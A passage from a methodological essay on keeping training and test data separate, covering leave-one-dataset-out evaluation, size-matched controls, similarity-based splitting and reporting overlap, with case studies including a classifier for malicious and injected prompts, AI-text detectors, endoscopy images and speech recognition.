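To check whether single-label datasets were responsible for the whole gap, Fomin looked at the mixed datasets alone. Their accuracy was 41.1 points lower with datasets left out than in cross-validation. Most of this gap came from BIPIA, which is 95% malicious and so almost a single-label dataset itself. Without BIPIA, the gap was 12.5 points, so accuracy also falls on datasets with a reasonable mix of labels. But this control doesn't rule out single-label datasets as the cause, because the classifiers still trained on them, and a shortcut learned from Enron emails can cause mistakes on a mixed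 dataset.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, six with Llama and one with Gemma. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the labels, and training the classifier so that its internal features didn't indicate which dataset a text came from. The changes in accuracy on the left-out data ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. These changes can't be subtracted from the gap in AUROC, which is a different metric, but they are much smaller than the accuracy gaps, which reach 25 points. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately, so better settings may exist.

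Fomin tried the most direct remedy, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, and it gave the worst result. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so deleting one damages the other. This explanation is plausible, but the effect was very uneven, with a gain of 21 points on one dataset and a loss of 34 on another.

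None of this proves that shortcuts cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim it does. Deleting 14 features that appeared to be shortcuts changed the average AUROC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carried the same information.

### Removing related datasets together

Leaving out one dataset is too lenient a test if similar data remain in training. For example, the New Plant Diseases dataset contains all of PlantVillage's grape pictures, so leaving out only PlantVillage would remove none of them from training data that included both datasets.

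Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts shared between wholly benign datasets. LODO eliminates only leakage within a dataset, although Fomin writes that it eliminates this leakage too. When one dataset is left out, the classifier still trains on any copies of its prompts in the others. Some of the high scores on left-out benign datasets, such as 99.6% on Dolly, could therefore be partly due to duplicates. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap, which is probably right.

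Datasets can also be closely related without sharing any prompts. To test this, Fomin left out whole categories at once and compared the results with those from leaving out single datasets.

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Instructions hidden in other content | 62.3% | 61.6% |
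| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The two datasets of direct harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are very similar. When only one was left out of training, the classifier could learn from the other, and its score on the left-out data was 26.5 points higher than when both were left out. Together they contain 920 prompts, less than 1% of the total, so the smaller training set can't explain the difference. In the next two categories, removing related datasets made little difference, and the score on one dataset of hidden instructions rose by 9.9 points.

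Researchers can use the overlap checks from the previous section to decide which datasets to group together. Datasets should be in the same group if they share an original source or if one team produced them with the same method. To test a model on a new genre, researchers have to leave all datasets containing that genre out of training, whoever made them.

Dataset names are an unreliable way to group texts by domain. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) trained AI-text detectors on 10,000 texts from each of four collections and tested them on seven test sets. On average, training on the matching collection gave an AUROC 0.06 higher than the best detector trained on another collection. The two exceptions were test sets from a collection called MAGE, where detectors trained on other collections did much better than those trained on MAGE. Stowe and Patil counted these test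 sets as in-domain because they belong to MAGE, but MAGE's creators had designed them as out-of-domain tests. It therefore isn't surprising that training on the rest of MAGE didn't help much.

### Training on one condition and testing on the others

With leave-one-dataset-out, the model can still learn from all the remaining datasets. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) instead trained each AI-text detector on a single condition. They collected 3,000 human texts from each of four datasets of scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven language models then wrote a counterpart to every text under six prompting strategies, producing 504,000 AI-written texts.

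Xia and colleagues trained each detector on one combination of dataset, language model and prompting strategy, then tested it with one of the three changed at a time. This shows more clearly than LODO which kind of change lowers accuracy. The detectors were nearly perfect on the condition they had trained on, and changing the dataset lowered accuracy the most. Detectors trained on abstracts got as little as 57% right on news, where guessing would get 50%, although detectors trained on reviews or answers did better there.

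Changing the prompting strategy usually had little effect on accuracy, except with a prompt that included three human-written examples. When only the training texts or only the test texts came from this prompt, accuracy fell to between 80% and 89%. This supports Thorat and Caines's suspicion that prompting caused their detectors to fail on an external set. Detectors trained on texts by Qwen or Solar were poor at recognising Llama's texts.

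Xia and colleagues also measured 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use, to see whether differences in style predicted the losses. Several features predicted the loss when the language model changed, but when the dataset changed, none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of features tested. The loss between datasets probably comes from many differences at once, so matching two datasets on one feature, such as use of the passive voice, is unlikely to remove it.

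The 57% figure is pessimistic for a detector in actual use, because developers would normally train it on more than one kind of text. When El Attar and colleagues trained on nine datasets and tested on a tenth, macro F1 fell by about 10 points on average.

### Keeping the training set the same size

Removing a source also shrinks the training set, and a model with less data usually does worse. To separate the two effects, the researcher trains a size-matched control on the full training data minus the same number of randomly chosen items, then compares it with the model that lost the source. In the CLIP experiments without drawings, each of the four training sets had 57 million pictures for the same reason. The lost data matters less for the malicious prompts, since the largest dataset held only 14% of the total.

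The control is essential when one source dominates the data. *ReuScope* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines a public collection of pictures from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a tiny camera that photographs the gut. Models must sort the pictures into ten classes. About 72% of the pictures in both the training set and the validation set come from one source, Kvasir-Capsule. Those pictures were taken from 41 recordings, each of which contributes to both sets, and a typical Kvasir-Capsule validation picture is one frame away from a training picture.

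The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, over ten training runs.

| Training data | Pictures | All validation pictures | Validation pictures from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 37,607 | 82.5% | 74.5% |
| Random selection | 10,596 | 77.9% | 69.5% |
| Kvasir-Capsule left out | 10,596 | 61.1% | 75.7% |

Leaving out Kvasir-Capsule lowered the score on the full validation set by 21.4 points. Deleting the same number of pictures at random lowered it by 4.6 points, so the other 16.8 points of the drop depend on which pictures were removed. But on validation pictures from the other sources, the model trained without Kvasir-Capsule scored slightly higher than the model trained on everything, and 6.2 points higher than the model trained after random deletion.

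Choi and colleagues warn against reading the 16.8 points as the amount by which near-identical frames had inflated the score, because the removal also took away useful examples. Only 66 training pictures of ulcers remained, all from a source called AIIMS, and the share of ulcers the model recognised in the full validation set fell from 97.6% to about 10%. A new model might fail on ulcers from Kvasir-Capsule for lack of examples even if no neighbouring frames had leaked.

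They therefore tried another control, which matched the number of pictures in each class as well as the total. A model trained on this set scored 73.4% on the full validation set but only 38.8% on pictures from the other sources. Most pictures of a given class in the matched set came from a single source, so the model could learn to guess the class from the source, the same shortcut that the single-label prompt datasets introduced. Researchers should check how sources and labels combine in a matched training set before relying on it.

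The collection also has an external test set of 4,385 pictures, all from AIIMS. In a separate experiment, the model trained on everything scored 28.0% on this set, the model with a random selection 27.9%, and the model without Kvasir-Capsule 26.9%. The lower score without Kvasir-Capsule could be due to chance. Including this source made almost no difference on the external set, although it had helped so much on the validation set, and a validation score above 80% did not indicate how badly the model would do on the external pictures.

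A size-matched control is just as useful when researchers add a source. *Fretiq* (2026) describes software that identifies which guitar string a player has plucked. Training on an additional kind of recording improved its accuracy on a held-out session by 25.8 points, but also made the training set 2.75 times as large. When the researchers cut the larger set to the size of the smaller one, 60,294 audio frames, the gain was still 25.3 points, so almost all of it came from the added kind of recording rather than the amount of data.

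### A speech-recognition team tests its own results

Researchers can also use retraining to check whether an improvement comes from their method or from training on the same datasets they test on. In *BuzzASR*, Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026) adapted Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to 102 languages by training a separate version for each. These versions made fewer errors than the original in 77 languages and reduced the character error rate by a factor of 2.8 on average. However, the training and test recordings came from the same two datasets, FLEURS and Common Voice. The original Whisper did not get this extra training, so some of the gain might come from adapting to those datasets rather than from specialising in a language.

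For 17 of the languages, Singh and colleagues trained new versions on FLEURS alone and compared them with versions trained on both FLEURS and Common Voice. The FLEURS-only versions had an error rate 1.15 times as high on Common Voice, but did better on FLEURS by a factor of 1.33. Singh and colleagues conclude that matching data explain part of the improvement over Whisper, but can't explain a factor of 2.8.

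This conclusion is reasonable, since even dividing 2.8 by the larger factor leaves an improvement of about 2.1. But the training sets differ in size, with about 10 hours of speech per language in FLEURS and up to 100 in the two datasets together. The higher error rate on Common Voice could come from having less training data, in which case familiarity with that dataset matters even less than the factor of 1.15 indicates. The 17 languages also include several that Whisper already handled well, such as Spanish and Italian, so the average for all 102 isn't quite the right comparison. Measuring the improvement over Whisper on Common Voice for the same 17 languages, with training on FLEURS alone, would answer the question more directly.

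### When retraining is too expensive or can't remove the source

Leaving out each dataset in turn takes $K$ training runs instead of one. For a logistic regression on stored activations, Fomin reports that each run takes minutes. Retraining is a greater burden for larger models. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) needed 61 experiments to apply leave-one-domain-out selection to five image benchmarks, and notes that other researchers rarely used the method because of the work involved.

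Two extra training runs are often enough for a particular external test set, one without the sources that the test set shares with the training data and one with the same amount of data removed at random. A smaller model can be a rough substitute if removing the shared sources has a similar effect at several model sizes.

Retraining only the last stage of a model without a dataset doesn't remove that dataset's influence on the earlier stages. All of the prompt datasets in Fomin's study are public, so the language models that supplied the activations may have been pretrained on them. The left-out scores measure how well the logistic regression performs on a dataset it wasn't trained on, but not how well the whole system would perform on prompts that were also new to the language model.

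## Building training and test collections that stay separate

Developers who are still collecting data can keep a genre out of the training data much more easily than they could remove it later, as researchers had to do to train CLIP without drawings. However, every way of keeping test data separate has a drawback.

### Choosing what to keep apart

Developers should first decide what they want a good score to establish, because that determines what the training and test data must not share.

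| The model should work on | Keep apart | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar places | Items and their near-duplicates | A search for duplicates |
| New people | Authors, speakers or patients | An identifier for every person |
| New sites or sources | Hospitals, websites or archives | All the training data from the reserved sites |
| New genres | Genres, wherever they come from | A model that never learns from those genres |
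| Later data | Periods | The most recent training data |

The right unit can differ even between two uses of the same recordings. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) audits the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heartbeats or electricity use. Two come from muscle signals recorded while five people made six kinds of grasp.

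In one dataset, the model has to recognise the grasp. Testing whether it works for new users requires people who are absent from the training data, but all five people appear in both the training and test sets. In the other dataset, the model has to recognise the person, so the same people must appear in both sets, but the test recordings should come from a different session. Each person had only one session, and the split divides its repetitions at random, so it can't test whether the model recognises people in a new session.

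### Reserving sources and genres first

The safest order is to list the available sources and genres, reserve some entirely for testing, and only then gather training data. Developers can set a web scraper to skip the reserved sites, but they still need to search the training data for copies afterwards, because other sites may have reposted the material.

Reserving several genres for testing is better than reserving one, which gives only one score. Each source should also supply items with every label. Otherwise a model can get the right answers by recognising the source, as happened with the driving videos.

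Every item should be labeled with its source, genre, date and, if it came from an earlier dataset, that dataset's name. Adding these labels is easy during collection, but reconstructing them for millions of items later is slow and error-prone.

Developers who reserve genres for testing can't train on them, which can make the model worse for its users. Once testing is over, they can train a final version on all the data. The earlier score still estimates how well their method works on unfamiliar genres, but they have no unfamiliar genre left for testing the final version.

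### MultiNLI's ten genres

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) reserved genres for evaluation when they built MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. A model has to decide whether the first sentence in each pair makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. The first sentences come from ten genres, but only five are in the training data: fiction, government documents, magazine articles from *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides.

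The matched test set covers the five training genres, and the mismatched test set covers the other five, which include face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters and the 9/11 Commission's report.

The three models scored almost the same on the matched and mismatched sets. ESIM, the best of them, got 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set, another model differed by 0.3 points, and the third scored 66.9% on both. Williams and colleagues expected a gap to emerge as models learned to fit the training genres better. Six years later, in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested much stronger models on the harder pairs from each set. The gap had still not appeared, and the best results were 88.4% matched and 88.2% mismatched.

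The held-out genres had a lot in common with the training genres, although the models may also have been able to handle new genres. A simple model trained only on telephone conversations scored 63% on face-to-face conversations, nearly a percentage point higher than on telephone conversations. Nine of the ten genres came from one archive, the Open American National Corpus.

The genres also shared an annotation procedure. The same group of 387 workers wrote the second sentences, one true, one false and one undecided for each first sentence. The instructions came in five versions, and three of the held-out genres shared a version with a training genre. Workers' habits can reveal the answer in any genre. In pairs with a negation, for example, the second sentence contradicted the first 48% of the time, compared with about a third overall.

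Reusing the instructions probably wasn't decisive by itself. ESIM scored 74.7% and 71.9% on the two held-out genres that had their own instructions, and between 71.2% and 71.9% on the other three. But all the versions of the instructions were similar, so we can infer little from these scores about what would happen with a different procedure.

The mix of genres may also have a small effect on the scores. ESIM scored 67.9% on *Slate*, an unusually hard training genre. Without *Slate*, its average on the training genres would be 73.4%, slightly above its mismatched score.

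Testing on an older dataset, SNLI, gives a very different impression of how well these models handle a new genre. SNLI's sentences come from image captions, and it was collected in much the same way as MultiNLI, though on another platform and with different instructions. ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI, but only 60.7% after training on MultiNLI. Some of that 26-point loss could come from differences in labelling rules. For instance, whether a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a boat sinking in the Atlantic depends on whether annotators assume it is the same boat.

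Developers who reserve genres for testing should consider having a separate group of people annotate them, with independently written instructions. The test and training annotators may then apply different rules, and the model would lose points for following the rules it learned. To check for this, both groups can label the same few hundred items.

### Splitting by similarity

Some collections have no obvious genres. A chemist with 10,000 molecules can instead divide them so that the training and test molecules are as dissimilar as possible. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, describe software that does this for any data with a measure of similarity. If $\pi(x)$ is the part of the split that holds item $x$, DataSAIL tries to minimise

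$$L(\pi) = \sum_{\{x,x'\}} [\pi(x) \neq \pi(x')]\,\text{sim}(x,x'),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two items are in different parts and 0 otherwise. $L$ is thus the total similarity between items on opposite sides of the split. Putting everything in one part would make it zero, so the user fixes the size of each part, and can also require each part to have the same mix of labels.

Finding the best split is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every large dataset. DataSAIL looks for a good split in four steps:

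1. It computes the similarity of every pair of items.
2. It groups similar items into clusters.
3. It uses a standard optimisation program to assign whole clusters to the parts, counting larger clusters more heavily.
4. It puts each item in the same part as its cluster.

On a dataset of toxic chemicals, about 50 clusters were enough for a good split, and using more than 150 did not improve it. Models generally did worse on splits with less leakage, as one would expect if they had relied on training items similar to the test items.

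Splitting data with two components, such as a drug and a protein, loses more data because DataSAIL has to discard any pair with one component in the training part and the other in the test part. If 80% of drugs and 80% of proteins were assigned independently to training and the rest to test, only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the pairs would remain.

According to DataSAIL's page in the Helmholtz software directory, users should choose a split that reflects the conditions in which the model will be used. If a company will only screen molecules like those in its training data, testing with a similarity-based split will underestimate the model's performance for that company.

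Developers should still search for duplicates when the total $L$ is low. One near-copy of a test molecule among thousands of dissimilar training molecules barely changes $L$, but a model could use that copy to predict the answer for the test molecule.

*Addendum* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2026) compared DataSAIL with splits that other researchers had designed for particular datasets, measuring leakage with a scaled version of $L$. DataSAIL had slightly less leakage than LP-PDBBind's split, at 0.428 against 0.448. That is a modest achievement, because DataSAIL minimises this quantity directly, whereas LP-PDBBind's creators limited the similarity of individual pairs. On PINDER, a dataset of interacting proteins, the original split had less leakage, at 0.007 against DataSAIL's 0.014.

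Similarity-based splitting also can't add anything to the collection. If the collection is a news corpus, even the test documents least similar to the training data will be news reports.

### Choosing test sets on which models do badly

Another approach is to pick external test sets that differ from the training data and are difficult for a model trained on that data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* to build BOSS, which has one training dataset and three external test sets for each of five language tasks. *Robustness in Large Language Models* lists BOSS among the main out-of-distribution benchmarks.

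For each task, they chose a large, varied training dataset and allowed at most one external dataset per text source. They averaged the text embeddings in each dataset and dropped candidates whose average was too close to that of the training data. Among the rest, they prioritized the datasets on which a model trained on the training data lost the most accuracy.

The table shows their candidates for sentiment analysis, where the model had learned from Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9% on Amazon's own test set.

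| Candidate | Contents | Similarity to Amazon | Average words | Accuracy | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 130 | 95.6% | No |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 57.3 | 14 | 47.4% | Yes |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 49.2 | 132 | 89.3% | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 229 | 92.7% | No |
| SST | Film reviews | 33.7 | 19 | 75.2% | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 20 | 49.9% | Yes |

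Yuan and colleagues have a good reason to want difficult test sets, since a benchmark can't show which methods are better if every model scores above 90%. Gupta and colleagues found 14 popular pairs of training and external test sets on which at least one model scored over 90% in-domain and at most 3 points lower on the external set. They suggest that robustness researchers use other pairs.

But a test set can be difficult for reasons unrelated to its domain. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp or IMDb is, yet the model did worst on it, probably because people wrote many of its sentences to fool a model. The three chosen sets also have by far the shortest texts, which give a model less information. DSC and IMDb have no neutral items, which makes them easier.

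For film reviews, the result depends heavily on which dataset represents the genre. Moving from product reviews to film reviews raises accuracy by 1.8 points with IMDb but lowers it by 15.8 points with SST.

Adversarial sets can share their source with the training data. For question answering, BOSS uses SQuAD for training and AdversarialQA as one of the external sets, but AdversarialQA consists of harder questions about SQuAD's passages. One of its external sets for detecting toxic comments consists of altered comments from the training dataset. Gupta and colleagues warn that such challenge sets may not reflect ordinary changes of domain, like a new genre.

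Pokharel and Agrawal consider a fall in performance a reasonably reliable sign of out-of-domain data. But in their own results, accuracy fell sharply between IMDb and SST2, although both are sets of film reviews. The drop probably occurred because their labels don't match. Selecting pairs by the largest drop would put this one first.

I think the greatest problem with this rule is that when a model really does generalise to a new genre, its good score counts against including that genre in the benchmark. Average losses on BOSS will therefore tend to exaggerate how much performance a model loses on a typical new domain. It is better to choose test sets by source and genre, and report the drop afterwards. Training a second model on the test domain can then show how much of the drop comes from the difficulty of the test set.

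### Newer test data

Developers can also test a model on items created after they gathered its training data. The training data then can't contain the test items, as long as the items' dates show when they were written rather than when they were uploaded. This is a good way to test whether a spam filter will still work next month.

However, data collected later can still come from the same source and genre as the training data. Next year's CNN reports will have the same source as this year's, and the newer measurements in BDB2020+ describe structures from the same archive as PDBbind's. In PLINDER, another protein–ligand dataset, Joeres and colleagues measured a leakage of 0.368 for the split by date and 0.068 for a split based on several kinds of similarity. The score also depends on the sizes of the parts, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

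Swelam and colleagues put seven UCR datasets in a separate category, "related periods". In these datasets, the training and test items come from different days or stretches of one continuing process, so the two sets may share seasons, events or operating conditions. If the days were assigned at random, the test also doesn't measure how well the model will do in a later period.

Newer test sets also go out of date, because future models can train on them. To test a claim about new genres, developers have to collect the later items from a reserved genre.

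### Saying that the domains are familiar

Sometimes developers want to test performance on familiar domains. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, ran a competition to find out whether one detector could recognise AI-written text from eight known domains, including news, recipes and poetry, and 11 known language models. They told the nine teams the domains and models in advance and held back only particular documents. They argue that a commercial detector will mostly encounter text from a few popular models, in a few kinds of document.

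The best detector caught 99.4% of the AI-written texts when its thresholds allowed it to wrongly flag 5% of the human-written ones. The organisers set a separate threshold for each domain, which is another advantage of knowing the domains beforehand.

The abstract states that all the domains and language models appear in training, so the term "cross-domain" in the competition's subtitle could easily mislead a reader. The organisers also warn that the result "does not imply generalization to unseen models".

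The organisers also disclosed possible flaws. The human texts came from public datasets that the teams could have used for training, though the organisers think this probably didn't matter. Only the AI-written recipes had numbered steps. After the organisers removed the most obvious clues of this kind and retrained a detector, its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67.

### What to report

After auditing pathology benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues called for disclosure of every dataset used to train the model, the overlap by patient and by hospital, and separate scores for overlapping and clean items. Nearly the same list, with coverage and a status added, works for other kinds of data.

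The separate scores matter because accuracy on repeated items can differ greatly from accuracy on the rest. In the UCR dataset Crop, 16.4% of the test items are exact copies of training items. The classifier that Swelam and colleagues tested got 99.2% of those right and 72.2% of the others. In another dataset, ElectricDevices, it got 36.5% of the copies right and 75.2% of the others, because some copies had conflicting labels.

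They also gave each dataset a status, judged by whatever unit would be new to the model in use:

- **Separated** (7 datasets): there are no exact duplicates, and the relevant unit differs between training and test data.
- **Concern** (41): at least one test item is identical to a training item, or the same unit appears in both.
- **Unclear** (65): the information needed to check is missing.

The other 15 datasets are the seven with related periods and eight that a program generated.

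A status can't replace the counts. Crop has 2,753 copied test items and FaceAll has one, but both get "concern".

Here is a completed report for an imaginary text classifier and an external set of 1,000 texts, half of them recipes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training sources | CNN news, Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, novels from Project Gutenberg |
| External sources | 250 BBC news reports, 250 Wikipedia articles, 500 recipes from a cooking site |
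| Item overlap | No identical texts; 4 near-duplicates, replaced before testing |
| Shared sources | 1 of 3 (Wikipedia) |
| Coverage | 0.25 by source, 0.50 by genre |
| Known source and genre (Wikipedia) | 240 of 250 correct (96%) |
| New source, known genre (BBC) | 230 of 250 correct (92%) |
| New source and genre (recipes) | 350 of 500 correct (70%) |
| Status for new sources | BBC and recipes separated; Wikipedia a concern |
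| Status for new genres | Recipes separated; the rest a concern |
| Status of the pretrained language model | Unclear; its training data are unpublished |

The overall score is 82%, but only the 70% on recipes is evidence of how well the classifier handles new genres. Even that evidence is limited, because the developers built the classifier on a language model that may have learned from millions of recipes.

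Tracing sources is slow, but software can now do much of it. For the UCR audit, AI agents read the original publications and drafted a record for each dataset, quoting the passages they relied on. Other agents checked the drafts, and the researchers settled the verdicts where the agents disagreed or had little confidence.

Swelam and colleagues never count "unclear" as a pass, and other researchers should adopt the same rule. Otherwise dataset creators could avoid a bad verdict by leaving out the identifiers that would reveal an overlap.
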